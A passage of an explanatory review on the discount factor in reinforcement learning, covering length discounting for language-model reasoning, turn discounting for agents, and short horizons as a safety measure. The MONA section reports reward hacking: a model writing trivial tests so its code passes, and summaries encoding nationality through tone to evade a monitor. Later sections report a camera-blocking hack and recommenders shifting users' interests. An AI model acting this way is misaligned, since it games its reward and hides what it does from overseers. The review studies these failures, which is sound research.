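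In the A/B example (1 now or 2 after three steps), B's return at γ = 0.7 is only 0.69. The construction adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to each of the three rewards before B's payment, and B's return becomes

0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.343 = 2.

The first state gets its 0.6 whichever action the agent takes, so A's return rises to 1.6, but B's return is now higher. An observer who saw this agent choose B and knew only the original rewards would conclude that its training discount was above 0.794, when it was 0.7. Inferring a training discount from behaviour therefore requires knowing the rewards the agent trained on.

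This construction needs the best policy's values, which training is supposed to find, so in practice Tessler and Mannor learn the new rewards while the agent plays. They compare stretches of recorded play and adjust the new rewards until the stretch with the higher real total also has the higher discounted total. This fails at γ = 0, because two episodes that begin the same way then have the same discounted total even if they end differently.

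The experiments used TD3 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with five seeds per discount. Without the new rewards, TD3 did best at γ = 0.99. The new rewards raised the average there from about 3,200 to 3,400 and also helped at lower discounts, although results varied more between seeds as γ fell. They did not fix the unstable learning above 0.99. A 6% gain at the best discount is modest for a method that needs much more computation. The method is more attractive when a designer must use a discount that is clearly too low.

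Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that raising γ may never close the gap between maximizing discounted return and maximizing total return if the agent can loop. In their example, moving from state 1 to state 2 gives a reward of −1. From state 2, the agent can finish with a reward of −1 or return to state 1 with a reward of γ. Starting from state 1, looping forever has a discounted return of −1, while finishing has −1−γ. Looping therefore has the higher discounted return for every γ between 0 and 1. But each loop loses 1−γ in undiscounted reward, so the total falls without limit, while the total for finishing is −2.

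The example is less damaging than it seems, because one of its rewards *is* γ, so raising the discount also changes the task. If the reward for going back is fixed at 0.9, finishing becomes better once γ passes about 0.966, as expected from Blackwell's theorem. The paper's bound on the loss in total return still matters in practice, because it contains a term proportional to 1−γ and to the length of the longest possible episode, and no amount of training at that γ removes this term.

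Yin and colleagues propose two repairs. The simpler one changes the value the program assigns to the end of an episode, which is normally 0. In their example, a value of 2/γ makes finishing the better choice. The other ranks past episodes by total return and reassigns their discounted returns in the same order, so the episode with the highest total gets the highest discounted return. It then changes the recorded rewards to match, spreading the changes over each episode. They report that this makes learning less sensitive to γ and improves results on long tasks.

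### Why γ can drop out of the objective altogether

Unlike the episodic tasks discussed so far, a *continuing* task, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, has no final score to compare with the discounted return. A natural measure is the long-run average reward per step, r̄, which has a simple relation to discounted value.

Let d(s) be the fraction of time that a policy spends in state s in the long run. If the current state is a random draw from d, then so is the next state, and the one after that. The expected reward is therefore r̄ at every step, and the expected discounted return is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …, which gives

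Σₛ d(s) V_γ(s) = r̄ / (1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest discounted value, averaged this way, for every 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The identity requires that the long-run fractions exist and don't depend on where the agent starts. γ must also be the same in every state, and each policy's values must be averaged over the states visited by that same policy. The identity also holds for other discounting rules if their weights have a finite sum, which rules out the hyperbolic rule.

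For example, suppose the A/B choice repeats every four steps, forever. Choosing A gives a reward of 1 at the first step of each round, and choosing B gives a reward of 2 at the last. The values at γ = 0.7 are as follows.

| Steps since the last choice began | Value if the agent always takes A | Value if the agent always takes B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
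| 3 | 0.92 | 2.63 |
| Average | 0.83 | 1.67 |

The average rewards are 0.25 and 0.5 per step, and dividing them by 0.3 gives the last row. Always taking B is twice as good on average, even at this low discount factor. But a Q-learning agent compares the two actions only at the moment of choice, in the first row, and takes A. The identity applies to what the designer measures, so γ can still lead ordinary algorithms that pick the best-looking action in each state to a worse policy.

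### The case against discounting as an objective

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use the identity to argue that γ cannot define the goal of a continuing task. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy always exists when the program can store a separate action for every state, but a network usually cannot represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one will typically be better in some states and another in others, and the definition does not rank them.

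Ranking policies requires a single number for each one, which means deciding how much each state matters. Naik and colleagues consider several weightings. Weighting states by how often the policy visits them gives the average reward, by the identity, and γ disappears. Letting γ approach 1 also gives the average reward. Counting only the starting state keeps γ in the objective, but a program that runs for years may never return to that state, and they see no reason why its first moments should matter most. Any other fixed weighting would have to be supplied as extra information.

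They conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly and treat γ, if they use it, as a setting of the algorithm. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses the same argument to motivate its methods.

The argument works well for a thermostat, whose owner has no reason to prefer comfort this year to comfort next year. It is much weaker where delay makes a reward worth less. Suppose a company can borrow and lend at 5% a year, and its program considers spending 100 now to earn an extra 1 every year forever. The extra income is worth 20 today, so the company should refuse. Average reward favours the plan, because a single payment of any size has no effect on an average over infinite time. The company values early income more, so its true objective is the discounted return from the start. That return is a single number for each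 policy, so even a network's policies can be clearly ranked.

The same goes for a process with a fixed chance of stopping at each step, which isn't really a continuing task.

Such a designer has a reason to put γᵗ back into the actor's update, since later decisions do matter less. But that γ would rarely be the one used in the software. For a program that acts once a second, an interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a discount of about 0.9999999985. A critic discount of 0.99 gives the same program a horizon of 100 seconds, which is far shorter than any ordinary interest rate would justify.

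## Language models: no discount by default, and a lower one for shorter answers

Most developers who train language models by reinforcement learning set γ to 1. Some have started to lower it to encourage shorter answers, since every extra word takes computing time and keeps the user waiting. A discount makes a correct answer worth less the longer it takes. The Tetris and Atari researchers, by contrast, lowered γ to make learning steadier and put up with any short-sightedness that came with it.

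### How an answer becomes an episode

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. In mathematics and programming, a checking program then gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. All earlier rewards are 0, so the expected undiscounted return is the chance of a correct answer.

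The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. Since every answer has a finite length, the return stays finite without a discount. A lower γ also has little of its usual benefit, because many of these methods don't bootstrap. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trains a value function but sets both γ and λ to 1, so its training targets are the actual final rewards. *EPO* (2025) also sets γ = 1 for agents that do simulated household and science tasks over many turns.

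At γ = 0.99, a common value for Atari and simulated robots, a final reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 0.004% of its weight. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that at γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300. At γ = 0.9999, the short answer would keep 97% of its reward and the long one would keep almost none.

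### A short method and a long one

Suppose a model can use a short method that is right 60% of the time and takes 200 tokens, or a long method that is right 80% of the time and takes 1,000. The expected discounted rewards are 0.6γ²⁰⁰ and 0.8γ¹⁰⁰⁰.

| γ | Short method | Long method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.99964 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9999 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The two methods have equal returns when γ⁸⁰⁰ = 0.75, or at a γ of about 0.99964. This is the Blackwell threshold for the pair, and above it the more accurate method always has the higher return. Between this threshold and 1, discounting still favors the shorter of two equally accurate methods. For example, a third method that is right 80% of the time in 700 tokens ties with the long one at γ = 1 and beats it at every lower γ.

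The threshold depends on the difference in accuracy between the two methods. If the short method were right 79% of the time, the long one would have the higher return only with γ above about 0.99998, an effective horizon of some 64,000 tokens. A developer who doesn't want to lose even one percentage point of accuracy therefore needs a γ much closer to 1.

### Accuracy first, length second

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Let p be a policy's chance of a correct answer, L the average length of its correct answers, H the length limit and ε = 1 − γ. The expected discounted reward is

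p × (1 − ε(L − 1)) + remainder,

where the remainder is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)ε². As ε shrinks, differences in p outweigh everything else, and L matters only between policies with the same p. Every Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest available accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. The proof also covers restricted sets of policies, such as those a network can represent.

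Ayoub and colleagues use the theorem to question the common belief that shortening answers reduces accuracy. The theorem partly supports their doubt, because the best policy wastes no tokens. But among the most accurate policies, even the one with the shortest answers may still give long ones, and shortening those further reduces accuracy.

The theorem also doesn't give a usable γ. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, which the researchers used in some tests, the remainder is at most 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 the bound rises to 2.1, which is more than the largest possible reward. Their explicit bound on the threshold doesn't help either, because it approaches 1 as the number of states grows, and here every possible text is a state. In practice they find γ by trial, lowering it as far as they can without reducing accuracy in training.

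### Training with a discounted reward

The reward for each answer in their experiments is

γᴷ × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + a formatting reward,

where K counts only the tokens the model spends on reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell by 0.5 to 1 points. The model sometimes left out the tags the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

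This method applies the same factor, γᴷ, to every token in an answer. The exact policy gradient does the same when the only reward comes at the end, because it multiplies the γᴷ⁻ᵗ in the return by γᵗ. So this method keeps the γᵗ that most actor-critic software omits.

A model pushed toward shorter answers can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, which they updated during training. They also adjusted the number of sampled answers where necessary, so that the discounted runs did not train on less text just because their answers were shorter.

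The next table shows part of their results. GSM8K is the school mathematics test, and the others are harder.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
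| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed within a point or so. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, took the same four tests as Phi-4, and its answers became 14% to 22% shorter. The large accuracy gains on AMC 2023 come from only a few questions, since the test has 40 and ten points is four questions.

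Accuracy held steady partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model and data set, they reported the run with the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount. The table therefore shows that a suitable γ existed in each case, but not that discounting generally preserves accuracy. In a separate sweep with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

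The training algorithm may also amplify the discount's effect. *GRPO*, which they used, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers are all correct and take 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, their rewards range only from 0.985 to 0.970, but their scores after the division are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. In a group where half the answers are wrong, a correct one scores about +1. On questions the model always gets right, length can therefore affect training as strongly as correctness does on other questions, even with γ very close to 1.

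### Discounts and length penalties

A more common way to get short answers is to subtract a penalty for each token. For short answers this is almost the same as a discount, because γᴷ is close to 1 − (1−γ)K. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard reward as 1 minus a small factor times the length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. The two methods differ more when answers are long. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens gets a reward of 0.22 with a discount, but −0.5 with the matching penalty of 0.001 per token, which is less than a wrong answer gets.

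Whether the length penalty applies to wrong answers also matters. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test that subtracted 0.005 per token from the reward for every answer, right or wrong. Llama-3.2-1B's GSM8K answers shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 on average, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 because the shorter answers had a smaller penalty. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead, the average reward would have been 0.36 for the original model and 0.31 for the shortened one, assuming every answer had the average length. A discount doesn't reduce the reward for a wrong answer, which is 0 at any length, so it gives the model no reason to make wrong answers shorter.

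In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a length penalty on all answers drove accuracy to zero, even when a correct answer earned five times the largest possible penalty. With those weights, a correct answer always earns more reward than a wrong one, so a policy that maximized reward would have stayed accurate. The collapse probably came from questions on which every sampled answer was wrong, where the model could gain reward only by writing less. The paper recommends hard limits on length instead.

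Any uniform length penalty has trouble with difficult questions. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty per reasoning step badly hurt results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A penalty that varied between steps matched the accuracy of one spread evenly across them, using 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes penalties that are more lenient on long answers and others that adjust to the model's current accuracy. A discount is already more lenient on long answers, because each further token removes a fixed share of a shrinking reward. It doesn't adjust to the model's accuracy unless someone keeps changing γ. Yang and colleagues call discounting for length largely unexplored and suggest studying how it interacts with explicit penalties.

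### Counting turns instead of tokens

An agent that searches the web or runs programs works in *turns*. In each turn, it writes something and reads the response from a tool or another program. If a developer treats each turn as one step, a discount favours fewer turns, regardless of their length.

GRPO is hard to apply turn by turn. Scoring one turn against a group would require several continuations from that turn, then several from each turn that follows, so the number of samples would grow exponentially. The usual workaround is to treat the entire interaction as one action with one score. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEM* that this effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. It also makes every episode one step long, which some researchers want for safety reasons. A developer can still multiply the final reward by γ raised to the number of turns,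 much as Ayoub and colleagues did with tokens, but all turns then share the same credit.

Liu and colleagues instead calculated a discounted return for every turn and normalised these returns over the whole batch. They tested this on a game where Qwen3-1.7B-Base had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the range each time. With enough turns, guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on would also always win, and at γ = 1 it would earn the same return. At γ = 0.9, a win on the 5th guess is worth 0.66 and a win on the 25th 0.08.

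Lower discount factors led to fewer turns, and the average moved towards log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues take as the optimum. Exact binary search does slightly better, averaging 4.9 guesses and never needing more than 6. Liu and colleagues say that earlier work with GRPO got efficient behaviour by tuning the maximum number of turns. The game is an easy case for discounting, because asking fewer questions never makes the agent less likely to find the number.

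Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) applies the idea to a research agent that takes 23 reasoning steps on average and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. In a correct attempt of T steps, step i receives the final reward times γᵀ⁻ⁱ, so the last step gets full credit and the first steps get less in a longer attempt. This is the usual actor-critic update, without the extra factor of γᵗ. The decay applies only to correct attempts, which is sensible if failures carry a negative reward, because discounting a penalty would encourage the agent to delay failure.

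The agent scored 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, up from 8.6% before training. Moonshot did not report the value of γ or a comparison with training without a discount, so the discount's share of that gain is unknown. In another of its tests, a version that could discard unneeded documents used 30% more steps and performed better, so using fewer steps was evidently not always an improvement.

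### Discounting to assign credit

Other developers discount by turn to help the model learn which turns mattered. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. A discount of 0.9 gave the best average on two tests, 46.9%, compared with 46.2% at γ = 1 and about 45% at 0.5 and 0.7. This is weak evidence for discounting. The comparison seems to mix two changes, because the scores at γ = 1 are identical to those of a version that also lacked partial rewards for failed attempts. Without the partial rewards, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

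*Back to the Definition* (2026) found that higher values worked better. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increased the score on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 95.6 to 96.9, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 76.3 to 81.0. According to the paper, too little of the final reward reaches the first steps when γ is low.

Different kinds of reward may need different discounts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested separate discount factors for the correctness reward and for a penalty on repeated text. One configuration used 1 for correctness and 0.99 for repetition. This makes sense because a correct answer may depend on a token thousands of steps earlier, while the text responsible for a repetition is usually close by.

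### Haste that spreads to hard tasks

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a low turn discount. They trained agents on AppWorld, where a task might be to move one alarm on a simulated phone and switch off the others. After every turn, their program reruns the checks that decide success and rewards any progress. It then compares whole attempts without a discount and adds a score for each turn, based on the return from that turn on, discounted by γ.

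Ma and colleagues call the effect of γ a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, each extra turn cuts the value of all later rewards by 5%, as seen from every earlier turn, whether the turn achieves nothing or is required by the task. Among groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of them. Recalculating the credit at γ = 1 lowered that share to between 5% and 16%.

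Removing the discount raised the average share of completed tasks from 68.5% to 71.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 68.2% to 78.2% for one with 9 billion and from 65.1% to 78.7% for one with 35 billion. The averages are over three runs. Results with the discount varied widely between runs, but the gains for the two larger models are well outside that variation. GiGPO, an older method with a default γ of 0.95, also did much better on those two models without the discount.

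For the 9-billion model, Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt had succeeded.

| Tasks | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 only after all attempts succeeded | γ = 0.95 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.2% in 16.4 turns | 93.2% in 15.7 turns | 88.6% in 14.0 turns |
| Medium | 78.7% in 21.5 turns | 71.1% in 20.1 turns | 64.8% in 18.0 turns |
| Hard | 19.4% in 31.2 turns | 15.4% in 28.1 turns | 9.8% in 24.1 turns |

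Their explanation is that harder tasks need the turns that discounting removes. But on the hard tasks, the faster agent did worse even by the discounted measure. At γ = 0.95, finishing seven turns sooner makes a success worth about 44% more, but the success rate fell by half. This comparison is rough because the turn counts include failed attempts.

One reason seems to be that the agent learned a general habit of finishing early. In the middle column, the discount applied only to training tasks that the agent had just solved on every attempt, yet the agent also took fewer turns on hard test tasks and failed more of them. The 4-billion model showed almost no such effect, so the habit may depend on the model or on how many tasks it solves in training.

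Ma and colleagues tested only 0.95 and 1. A discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, which is short for tasks that take 30. A value such as 0.99 might have removed wasted turns with less harm to performance. Ayoub and colleagues' rule of rejecting any γ that lowers training accuracy might have ruled out 0.95 from the start. But a check on training tasks can miss a habit that hurts performance on harder ones. In the first 50 training steps, three of the methods Ma and colleagues compared had similar success on the training tasks and differed mainly on held-out tasks.

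## Short training horizons as a safety measure, and where they fail

So far, designers have shortened the training horizon to get steadier learning or shorter answers. Some safety researchers want to shorten it to make the agent short-sighted. If training rewards an agent only for its current step, the agent gains nothing in training from using that step to set up a larger reward later.

A short training horizon is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call a hack *multi-step* if it needs at least two steps that raise the reward only in combination. Better data doesn't remove this reason for a short horizon. In the random environments of Jiang and colleagues, the best discount factor rose with more data because the errors were accidental and more data reduced them. A reward hack comes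 from a flaw in the reward itself, so an agent that learns better will find it more reliably.

### One-step training with an overseer's approval

An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to scheme, but it also has no reason to do anything useful that takes time. In the A/B example it takes the 1 now and never the 2 after three steps. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the one-step training and adds a second reward. An overseer, which can be a person or a program, estimates how much each action improves the agent's prospects. In each state s, training favours the action a with the largest value of

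r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward.

Suppose the overseer understands that B leads to a reward of 2 and gives it an approval of 2. Then B scores 2, A scores 1, and the agent learns to take B. If B leads to that reward only through a trick that the overseer doesn't foresee, its approval is 0 and the agent learns to take A. This works even if the overseer never detects the trick, as long as it doesn't give approval for results it can't explain. The approval therefore must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

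If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the formula is the undiscounted Bellman equation and the one-step agent acts optimally. (Tessler and Mannor's altered rewards are equivalent at γ = 0, but they learned them from recorded outcomes, which MONA rules out.) If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

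Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA narrows what the agent has an incentive to control. They draw a diagram of what influences what, and count the agent as having an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it trains on. Under ordinary training this includes every later state and reward, while under MONA it includes only the current state, reward and approval. Because approval is still included, the agent can gain by making its action look better to the overseer than it is.

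### Two tests with language models

The researchers gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards to isolate the effect of the horizon. The two methods differed only in whether reward from later steps counted towards earlier steps.

In one task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a frozen copy of the model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent gained nothing from making the second step easy, and its program sorted the list.

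Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but programs written by the MONA-trained models did better on hidden tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the model already solved such problems too well to improve, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. They think this instruction affected what it tried during training.

In the other task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) and matched their finances 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

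With ordinary training, the agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. Its summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English applicant with the same income and expenses as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

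The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to be why the agent hides nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the agent still encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

Ordinary training does not always find a scheme that would earn more reward. In an auction task, two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. With ordinary training, they tried various forms of collusion but settled on ordinary bidding, which they also settled on under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues list the experiment as inconclusive.

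### Lengthening the horizon step by step

The researchers used a third task, Camera Dropbox, to compare horizons from 1 step to the full 50. On a grid of 16 squares, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more reward if it blocks the camera's view with one box and then puts both in the hole. For the approval, the researchers used the values of a policy that does the task as intended, sometimes with random errors added. They then calculated the best behaviour for each horizon they tested.

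When approval was accurate, the one-step agent did not hack, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but some horizons still gave strong performance without hacking, even with a lot of noise. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval.

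In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied how many it took to block the camera. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be without hacking. Choosing a safe maximum horizon therefore requires knowing the length of the shortest hack, which a designer would rarely know. Denis's example has a similar problem, since choosing a safe minimum γ requires knowing the longest worthwhile walk.

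These horizons are cut-offs rather than discounts, so rewards beyond them have no weight. Hacks that take longer than the horizon are still possible, because their first steps may earn reward on their own.

A longer horizon can reduce total reward. In one constructed example, a one-step agent happens to take a path with a total return of 91, while a two-step agent chooses a path with a return of −91.

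The discount factor in the code also does not always reflect the training horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) lists γ = 1 among the settings of the released neural-network version. The program gets its short horizon by cutting each recorded episode into one-step pieces, so there is no later reward to discount. From the released results, Heath reports hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA, and rates of intended behaviour of 7.7% and 99.9%, respectively.

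The safety of a short horizon also depends on how much a single step contains. If developers treat a language model's whole interaction as one action, each episode has only one step, but a long interaction can fit an entire scheme inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step, such as a program that looks up the expected answer to each test.

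### Approval that depends on results

Checking outcomes to make the approval more accurate can bring back the hack. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the agent's summary. The agent again learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would make the profitable decision, even though the agent's own training still covered only one step.

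A prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and drive up the approval without the overseer knowing why. At the extreme, an overseer could let every episode play out and use the final total as the approval, which would be ordinary reinforcement learning. The horizon that matters for safety is therefore how long after an action its real consequences can still affect the reward, and setting γ = 0 doesn't limit that.

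If the overseer's approval doesn't depend on results, the agent can't learn a strategy that the overseer would not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. That would be a pure loss in Go, where the reward is exactly right. In the programming task, where the reward was flawed, MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs. In 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still mostly notice and correct.

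The Camera Dropbox results also relied on approval calculated from a policy that already did the job properly, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced this approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple learned classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box can't hack either. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. It is unclear whether longer training would bring back the competence, the hacking or both.

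### Incentives that an outer loop can reveal

MONA controls what each update to the agent rewards, but many training systems also have an outer loop that compares several agents and keeps the better ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an outer loop can produce far-sighted behaviour in agents that train with γ = 0.

They separate three questions about an incentive. It is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. Suppose a program recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It could raise its score by driving away users who are hard to predict, so that incentive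 is present. But if its training never connects its recommendations with which users turn up later, the incentive stays hidden.

One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. At each step, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

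Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, for an average reward of −0.5, although always cooperating would average 0. The designer wants the agent to defect here, since defection shows that it ignores later reward.

The agent was a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting. Trained with a basic policy-gradient method at γ = 0, it almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each agent's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often came to cooperate most of the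 time.

The outer loop's copying can outweigh the inner training's push towards defection, partly because the outer loop compares agents over intervals longer than a step. An agent that has been cooperating tends to have a higher reward by the end of an interval, so the outer loop copies it. A larger population is more likely to include an agent that happens to cooperate a lot.

Cooperation also appeared when the interval was one step, which needs another explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to benefit from their own earlier choices. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating agents and no inner training. One agent switches to defecting and gets 0.5 while the others get 0, so the outer loop replaces a second agent with a copy of the defector. At the next step the copy gets 0.5, but the original defector drops to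 −0.5. If the example continues for one more step, both defectors get −0.5 while the cooperators still get 0, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors.

Two control experiments support these explanations. In the first, the outer loop was an ordinary learning algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0, which estimates the average immediate reward of each action. Because the agent tends to repeat itself, most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, which makes cooperation look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This required a specially chosen starting state and one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and without them the agent always learned to defect.

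Meta-gradient methods also have an outer loop with its own discount, but there the change shows up in γ. In these experiments, γ stayed at 0 while the behaviour changed, so an inspector who checked the training discount would have found nothing wrong.

### Moving the agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*. They ran as many copies of the environment as agents and moved every agent to a different copy after each step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent to arrive, which may be a defector, so cooperating no longer improves an agent's score relative to the others.

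In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also worked in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made later guesses easier, and it completely prevented the Q-learning failures.

A short training horizon did not work as a safety measure in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic, and people used the service more if they liked what they saw. The recommender learned only to predict clicks. Adding population-based training over 20 recommenders made the predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster, and interests ended up further from where they began.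 Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive to change users.

Context swapping made no clear difference to these shifts. The researchers think it was unsuitable because the copies of the service drifted apart, so a good recommendation in one could be a poor one in another. Real services would differ at least as much.

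These are very small models, and the strongest effects needed large populations. A developer who trains three myopic agents and keeps the best is applying the same kind of selection, but much less of it. The result still matters for MONA, because tuning a MONA agent's settings by the total reward of whole episodes could favour the multi-step hacks that the inner training ignores. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this.

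### A network that learns how to learn

An outer algorithm can also build a learning procedure inside a single network. Suppose an agent plays a row of slot machines for a while, as in the bandit problem, and then moves to a new row. Its network has a memory of recent choices and rewards. Over many rows, the training algorithm slowly changes the weights to raise reward, which favors weights that use the memory to make better choices. After training, the weights can stay fixed while the agent still improves on every new row as its memory fills up. It does this with a learning procedure that training produced and the designer did not write.

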